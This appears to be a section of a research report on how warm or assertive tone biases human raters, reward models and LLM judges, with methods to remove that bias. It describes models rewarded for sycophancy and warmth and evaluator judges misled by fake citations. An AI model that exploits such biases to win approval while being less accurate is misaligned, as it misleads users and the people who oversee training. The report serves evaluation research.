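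### When gentle wording means real doubt

A rater who ignores tone may miss information. If a chatbot writes "I'd be a little careful with that dose", the soft wording might signal uncertainty, and a pharmacist who treats it as mere politeness would miss the warning.

Polite wording can sound like doubt. "It might be worth taking a bit less" could mean that the evidence is mixed, or that the dose is dangerous and the chatbot has phrased the warning gently to avoid causing alarm. A patient who mistakes a polite warning for an uncertain one may keep taking the same dose. The chatbot could be just as kind by saying "I'm not certain, because the right dose depends on how well your kidneys work", which also shows the patient what to find out.

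Raters can reward an answer for expressing doubt without rewarding it for warmth. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec ranked answers in this order: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The ranking doesn't include warmth, but it places a hedged answer lower than a confident one when the answer is right and higher when it is wrong. Suppose hedging lowers the score of a right answer by one point. If it raises the score of a wrong answer by one point, hedging improves the expected score only when the answer is more likely wrong than right. If it raises the score of a wrong answer by nine points, as it might for a drug dose, hedging improves the expected score whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. OpenAI gave no such numbers, but it said that higher stakes call for more explicit doubt.

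The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained were less accurate, so a rater who knew only that an answer came from one of them should trust it slightly less, whether or not warmth caused the difference. Friendliness would be a reason to trust an answer more if friendly answers were right more often.

Gentle wording can be both accurate and kind in a reply to the bereaved user. Nobody knows whether a journal or a support group will help this person, so the chatbot can say "it could be valuable" without overstating the likely benefit.

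### Whether raters can keep the scores apart

Scoring tone and accuracy separately assumes that a rater's opinion of an answer's tone won't affect how they score its facts. Nisbett and Wilson's students, Hosking's crowdworkers and one of the three psychiatrists all showed signs of a halo effect, which is evidence against this assumption.

The cancer app ratings give slightly more reason to think that experts can judge tone separately from correctness. If each expert had based every score on one general impression, the experts should have agreed about as well on tone as on correctness, and they did not. One expert gave average scores of 4.88 for correctness and 3.80 for tone. Another gave the lowest average of the six on all three qualities, which could come from a general impression or just from being strict. Tone could still have had a smaller effect on the correctness scores. To measure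 that, the researchers would have had to show experts the same advice in different tones.

A developer who doesn't trust raters to score accuracy and tone separately can give the two jobs to different people. For an answer about medication, a pharmacist can check the dose without scoring the tone, and the patient can say whether she understood the answer and felt respected. This also gives each question to the person best able to answer it. A warm tone can still influence the pharmacist, but at least she isn't asked to think about it.

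Scoring each quality separately is wasted effort if the scores are then combined. Ng and colleagues report each quality separately, but they also propose an average for each group of raters, and expect a system that scores around 4 or higher to have a better chance of doing good. Advice that experts scored 2 for correctness and 5 for both tone and length would average 4. For doses and code, it is safer to require that an answer pass on correctness before its tone counts.

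Such a rule requires someone to decide what kind of request each one is, but people don't sort their requests that way. A woman whose father has just died might ask how many of his leftover sleeping tablets she can take. She is asking about a dose, but she also needs comfort and may be at risk. A reply that gives the correct dose but ignores her grief and the possible risk could be as dangerous as a tender reply that gives the wrong dose. Weights fixed in advance for "medical" or "emotional" requests would give at least one of those replies the wrong score.

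## Removing tone before people rate the answers

Asking raters to ignore tone is unlikely to be enough to keep it out of their ratings. Hosking's crowdworkers let an answer's irrelevance affect how they judged its facts, even though they were told to ignore it. A developer can instead change what raters see, adjust their votes statistically, have different people rate facts and tone, or correct the reward model. Each method can remove useful information along with the tone.

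### Rewriting answers into one style

A language model can rewrite every answer in the same flat style, and raters then see only the rewrites. The model should also rewrite answers that were already plain. Otherwise, any patterns the model introduces will appear only in the answers that were originally warm.

The evidence that removing tone works is indirect. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested a similar idea on LLM judges, which tend to favour their own answers, by having another model rewrite both competing answers in the same humorous style. Self-preference scores fell from 8.4% to 5.9% for a small Qwen model and from 2.0% to 1.2% for a large one. Most of the preference remained, perhaps because the judges were partly responding to content.

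A rewriter can also change content, as in these invented examples.

| Original | Careless neutral version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 400 mg should be fine, but I'm honestly not sure if you have kidney trouble. | 400 mg is a safe dose. | The rewriter deleted a doubt that mattered |
| Great question! Yes, a 20% rise cancels a 20% fall. | No. A 20% fall and a 20% rise leave 96% of the starting value. | The rewriter repaired the error |

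If a rewriter corrects a mistake while removing tone, the rater approves an answer that no user will receive, and the faulty model gets the credit. Removing hedges is also worse than it looks. Rathi and colleagues found that people take plain statements as confident, so a rewriter that removes every hedge makes all the answers sound sure.

To catch such changes, one checker can list the claims in the original and how certain each one is, and another can do the same for the rewrite without seeing the original. They then compare the lists to find claims that are missing, new, stronger or weaker in the rewrite. The developer should also plant known errors in some answers and count how many remain after the rewrite.

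Small checks can miss many faulty rewrites. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) inspected 50 rewritten examples for each of three kinds of wording and confirmed that the rewrites kept the facts. Even if all 50 examples in a sample are sound, up to 6% of the rest could plausibly be faulty, or 600 answers in a batch of 10,000.

### Adjusting the votes afterwards

Developers can also leave the answers alone and estimate how much of a model's success came from its style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group behind Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) did this by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

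log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

The log-odds are the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. Each z measures how the two answers differ on one feature, and each γ is a weight that the regression estimates from the votes. For length, the calculation starts with this ratio and then puts it on a common scale with the other features:

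(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 20-token difference in length therefore counts much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the analysis. A language model, told to ignore the user's messages, sorted the chatbots' replies into five tones.

| Feature | Weight in 2024 | Weight in 2025 |
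|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | – | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | – | −0.003 |

Length matters far more than anything else. A one-unit lead in length gives a model a 56% chance of beating an equally strong rival. Emojis hardly matter once the formula includes tone.

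The weights imply that tone has a much smaller effect than the raw votes suggest. In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Suppose 10% of answers are very positive, 40% are neutral, and the common scale is in standard deviations. A very positive answer would then beat a neutral one only about 53% of the time if the models, length and formatting were the same. Other differences between the answers would account for the gap between 53% and 64%.

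A single weight for each tone also hides differences between requests. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them.

The 2024 adjustment moved GPT-4o mini from sixth place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from sixth to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The 2025 version lowered Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7. Moves of one or two places mean little. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing a very small, carefully chosen fraction of the votes can change which models rank highest.

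Two imaginary models illustrate the adjustment. Model A beats model B in 60% of battles. A's answers are one unit longer than B's and very positive, while B's are neutral.

- A 60% win rate is a log-odds of 0.405.
- Length accounts for 0.238 of this.
- Tone accounts for 0.104, on the same assumptions as before.
- The remaining 0.063 is A's lead in strength, equivalent to winning about 52% of battles.

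Suppose A's answers are longer because they include warnings about side effects that B leaves out. The regression includes length but not warnings. If half the weight on length comes from voters who reward such content, the adjustment subtracts 0.119 too much, and A's win rate should be about 55%.

This can happen even though the formula gives each model its own strength. The weight on length becomes too large when a model's longer answers also tend to be its better ones, not simply because a model is both better and wordier than its rivals. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. The weight on warmth will be too small if a model's warmer answers contain more errors and voters notice some of them, and the adjustment will then leave part of the reward for warmth in place.

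Developers can adjust LLM judges' verdicts in the same way. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), a style-adjusted ranking by an LLM judge agreed 98.6% with the style-adjusted ranking from human votes. But people and LLM judges can agree on a ranking while missing the same errors.

The adjustment also corrects the scores of whole models, so it does not identify the individual wrong answers that voters accepted for sounding certain.

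### Different people for facts and tone

If checkers read the original answers, giving them the facts and nothing else may not protect them from tone. Hosking's crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers even when marking errors was their only task. A stricter procedure keeps the wording away from them:

1. Someone turns the answer into a list of plain claims, including any stated doubts.
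2. Checkers compare each claim with a source, without seeing the answer.
3. Other people read the whole answer and score its tone.
4. The developer keeps the two scores separate, or requires a pass on facts before tone counts.

Asking one judge several questions is a weaker form of this. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) includes a prompt that has a judge assess relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity one at a time. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested a similar idea in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* on eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. They asked the models either for one overall verdict or for six verdicts on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, which they then averaged. An emotional tone biased all eight models with both methods. Tone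 may have affected the accuracy verdict less than the average shows, but the models still read the emotional wording before answering each question.

Splitting the work fails when the answer leaves out something important. "Paracetamol relieves pain" and "adults can take two tablets" would both pass, although a patient also needs to know the daily limit. Checkers therefore need the user's question and a list of points that a safe answer must cover. The person who lists the claims can also drop a hedge, as a rewriter can.

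The work is also slow. If each answer contains 12 claims and each claim takes two minutes to check, 10,000 pairs of answers would take 8,000 hours. For training data, a developer could probably check only a sample.

### Correcting the reward model

Developers can also keep the ratings and train the reward model on extra pairs, each containing two versions of one answer that differ only in tone. They can label the plain version as the winner or call the pair a tie, and the choice has a large effect.

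Suppose raters chose the warm version in 65 of the 100 such pairs in the original data. The reward model then learns a bonus of about 0.6 for warmth.

| Extra pairs | Warm version's share of wins | Learned bonus for warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0.62 |
| 30 with the plain version as winner | 50% | 0 |
| 100 with the plain version as winner | 32.5% | −0.73 |
| 100 ties | 57.5% | 0.30 |

Training pairs in which the plain version of an answer always beats the warm one can exactly cancel the reward model's bonus for warmth, but too many of them make the model score warm answers lower than plain ones. Pairs labeled as ties can't reverse the preference this way, but it takes a great many of them to remove the bonus.

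Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs for each of their five features, including sycophancy, and labeled the altered version in each pair as the worse answer. After this training, the models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often models and people preferred the altered version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

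Disagreement rose to 44% on the sycophancy pairs, the exception noted earlier. This may be because people chose the sycophantic version about half the time, so a reward model that learned to always reject it would disagree with them on about half the pairs.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used ties to help train a reward model. In their method, Crome, a language model first names the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites existing answers to be better or worse on one quality at a time, and the better version counts as the winner. To create ties, the researchers attach a pair of answers to an unrelated question. Neither answers that question, so the reward model should learn not to prefer one for its style.

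Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, and by up to 13.2% in the safety category. Developers who use it do not have to predict which features of style will cause problems. The pairs with damaged facts could also restore some of the weight that correctness loses when raters miss errors, which removing a bonus for warmth would not do. However, these gains are on general tests, which do not measure how much the reward model's preference for friendly or assertive wording changed.

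Both methods rely on language models to write the pairs. If the plain version of an answer cites research and the warm version does not, as in one of Bharadwaj's examples, the reward model may learn to reward the citation and keep rewarding warmth as well. Crome also depends on the language model's list of good qualities, so it will reward kindness if the list includes it.

### LLM judges as a substitute

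LLM judges are cheap. The five current ones that Lukassen and colleagues tested cost $0.31 to $7.28 per 1,000 verdicts. But tone also affects LLM judges, often more strongly than it affects people.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested tone using 150 maths and science questions. For each question, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two answers that both reached the right result, one clearer than the other, and then rewrote one of them in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The table shows how often each judge picked the clearer answer.

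| Judge | No added tone | Clearer answer emotional | Other answer emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 42% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 38% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 30% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 27% | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 71% | 82% |

Current AI judges heavily penalise emotional wording. They penalised cheerfulness least, but a cheerful rewrite of the clearer answer still changed the typical judge's verdict about 44% of the time. Voters on LMArena mildly preferred positive answers, so a developer who replaced those voters with these judges could turn a small bonus for warmth into a large penalty.

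The penalty may be partly deserved, because the rewrites may have changed clarity as well as tone, as Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge. One angry rewrite begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", which is not a clear way to start an explanation. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. Both answers were correct, so the test doesn't show that tone makes judges accept errors.

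Yin and colleagues did use wrong answers. They either made the wrong answer assertive and the right one hesitant, or added invented citations and scholarly language to the wrong one and left the right one plain. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer, with and without a warning about that kind of wording.

| Judge | Assertive wrong answer | With warning | Wrong answer with fake authority | With warning |
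|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 99% | 79% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 96% | 71% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 93% | 96% | 51% | 75% |

Assertive wording rarely fooled these judges, at least on factual questions. Fake authority fooled them much more often, and it lowered the smallest judge's accuracy to the level of guessing.

The warnings may be a weaker remedy than they look, because the wrong answer always carried the suspicious wording. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. Warned judges may also be harsher on genuine citations, which the experiment could not detect. Asking judges to review their own verdicts for bias helped less with fake authority. The reviewing judge typically recognised that a citation was invented but still declared the verdict unbiased.

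In Lukassen's tests, by contrast, current judges marked answers down for fake citations. When the better answer had one, the typical judge's accuracy fell from 67% to 31%. The results may differ because Yin's citations were part of the argument for a false claim, whereas Lukassen's were added at the end of an answer and were sometimes absurd, such as one in which Nelson Mandela comments on a bird that leaves its nest.

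AI judges also tend to favor formatted answers more strongly than people do. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges chose an answer with headings and lists over the same content in plain prose 73% to 97% of the time. Two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, though they saw only 30 pairs.

Giving a judge access to evidence doesn't fully solve the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that used its tools to confirm that an AI agent had moved all 200 rows of a database. The judge still failed the agent because it was shown a criticism of the work falsely attributed to an expert. It was misled by a claim about a source rather than by tone, but a reviewer who delegates checking to a model should know that this can happen.

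### A direct test of neutral rewriting

None of the studies described here had the same people rate both original and neutralised answers whose correctness was known. The study by Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest, but its raters chose between two versions of an answer and did not judge whether either was correct.

A direct test could start with real chatbot answers to questions that have an answer key, choosing them so that half are correct. A model would rewrite each answer in a neutral tone, and checkers would confirm that the rewrite kept the same claims and doubts. The model would then rewrite the neutral version in the original tone, so that both versions are rewrites, as in Bharadwaj's experiment. Each rater would judge 20 neutral answers and 20 in the original tone, with half of each correct, and would never see the same answer twice. Different raters would see different versions,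 so that every answer is rated in both.

Raters would first say whether each answer was correct and then rate its quality. If they accepted fewer wrong answers in the neutral version but also fewer right ones, the rewriting would only have made them stricter. The researchers should separately analyse answers that express doubt. If raters judged those less accurately after the rewrite, the neutral style would have removed something useful.

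The test does not have to be large. If rewriting cuts the false acceptance rate from 42% to 30%, as in the first section's example, researchers would need about 250 verdicts on wrong answers in each version, or 25 raters, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a change of 0.3 in d′ would take about 70 raters. These figures treat all verdicts as independent, so a real study should recruit more raters.

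### Training, red-teaming and product tests

For training, correcting the reward model is the most practical choice, because it uses ratings the developer already has and covers far more answers than people could check. Tied pairs are the safer way to reduce a bonus for tone, and pairs with planted errors can increase the reward for correct answers. The developer still needs people to check the facts in a sample of high-scoring answers, since the scores cannot reveal errors that neither the reward model nor its raters detected.

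Red-teamers should split the task between two people rather than rewrite the output. One person can use the original text or the log of actions to judge what the output would enable someone to do, while another assesses how the model behaved towards the tester. Red-teamers need the exact wording as evidence, and a rewriter might drop the one step that makes a set of instructions dangerous, or turn a half-hearted refusal into a firm one.

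In a product test, users should see the answers as they will appear in the product, because the developer wants to know how they react to the tone too. Statistical adjustment can then suggest how much of a rise in approval came from length or cheerfulness, but it is better to randomly assign users versions that differ only in tone. Neither method shows whether the answers became less accurate, so the developer also needs to check the facts separately, and a bad result should be able to block a launch however much users like the new version.
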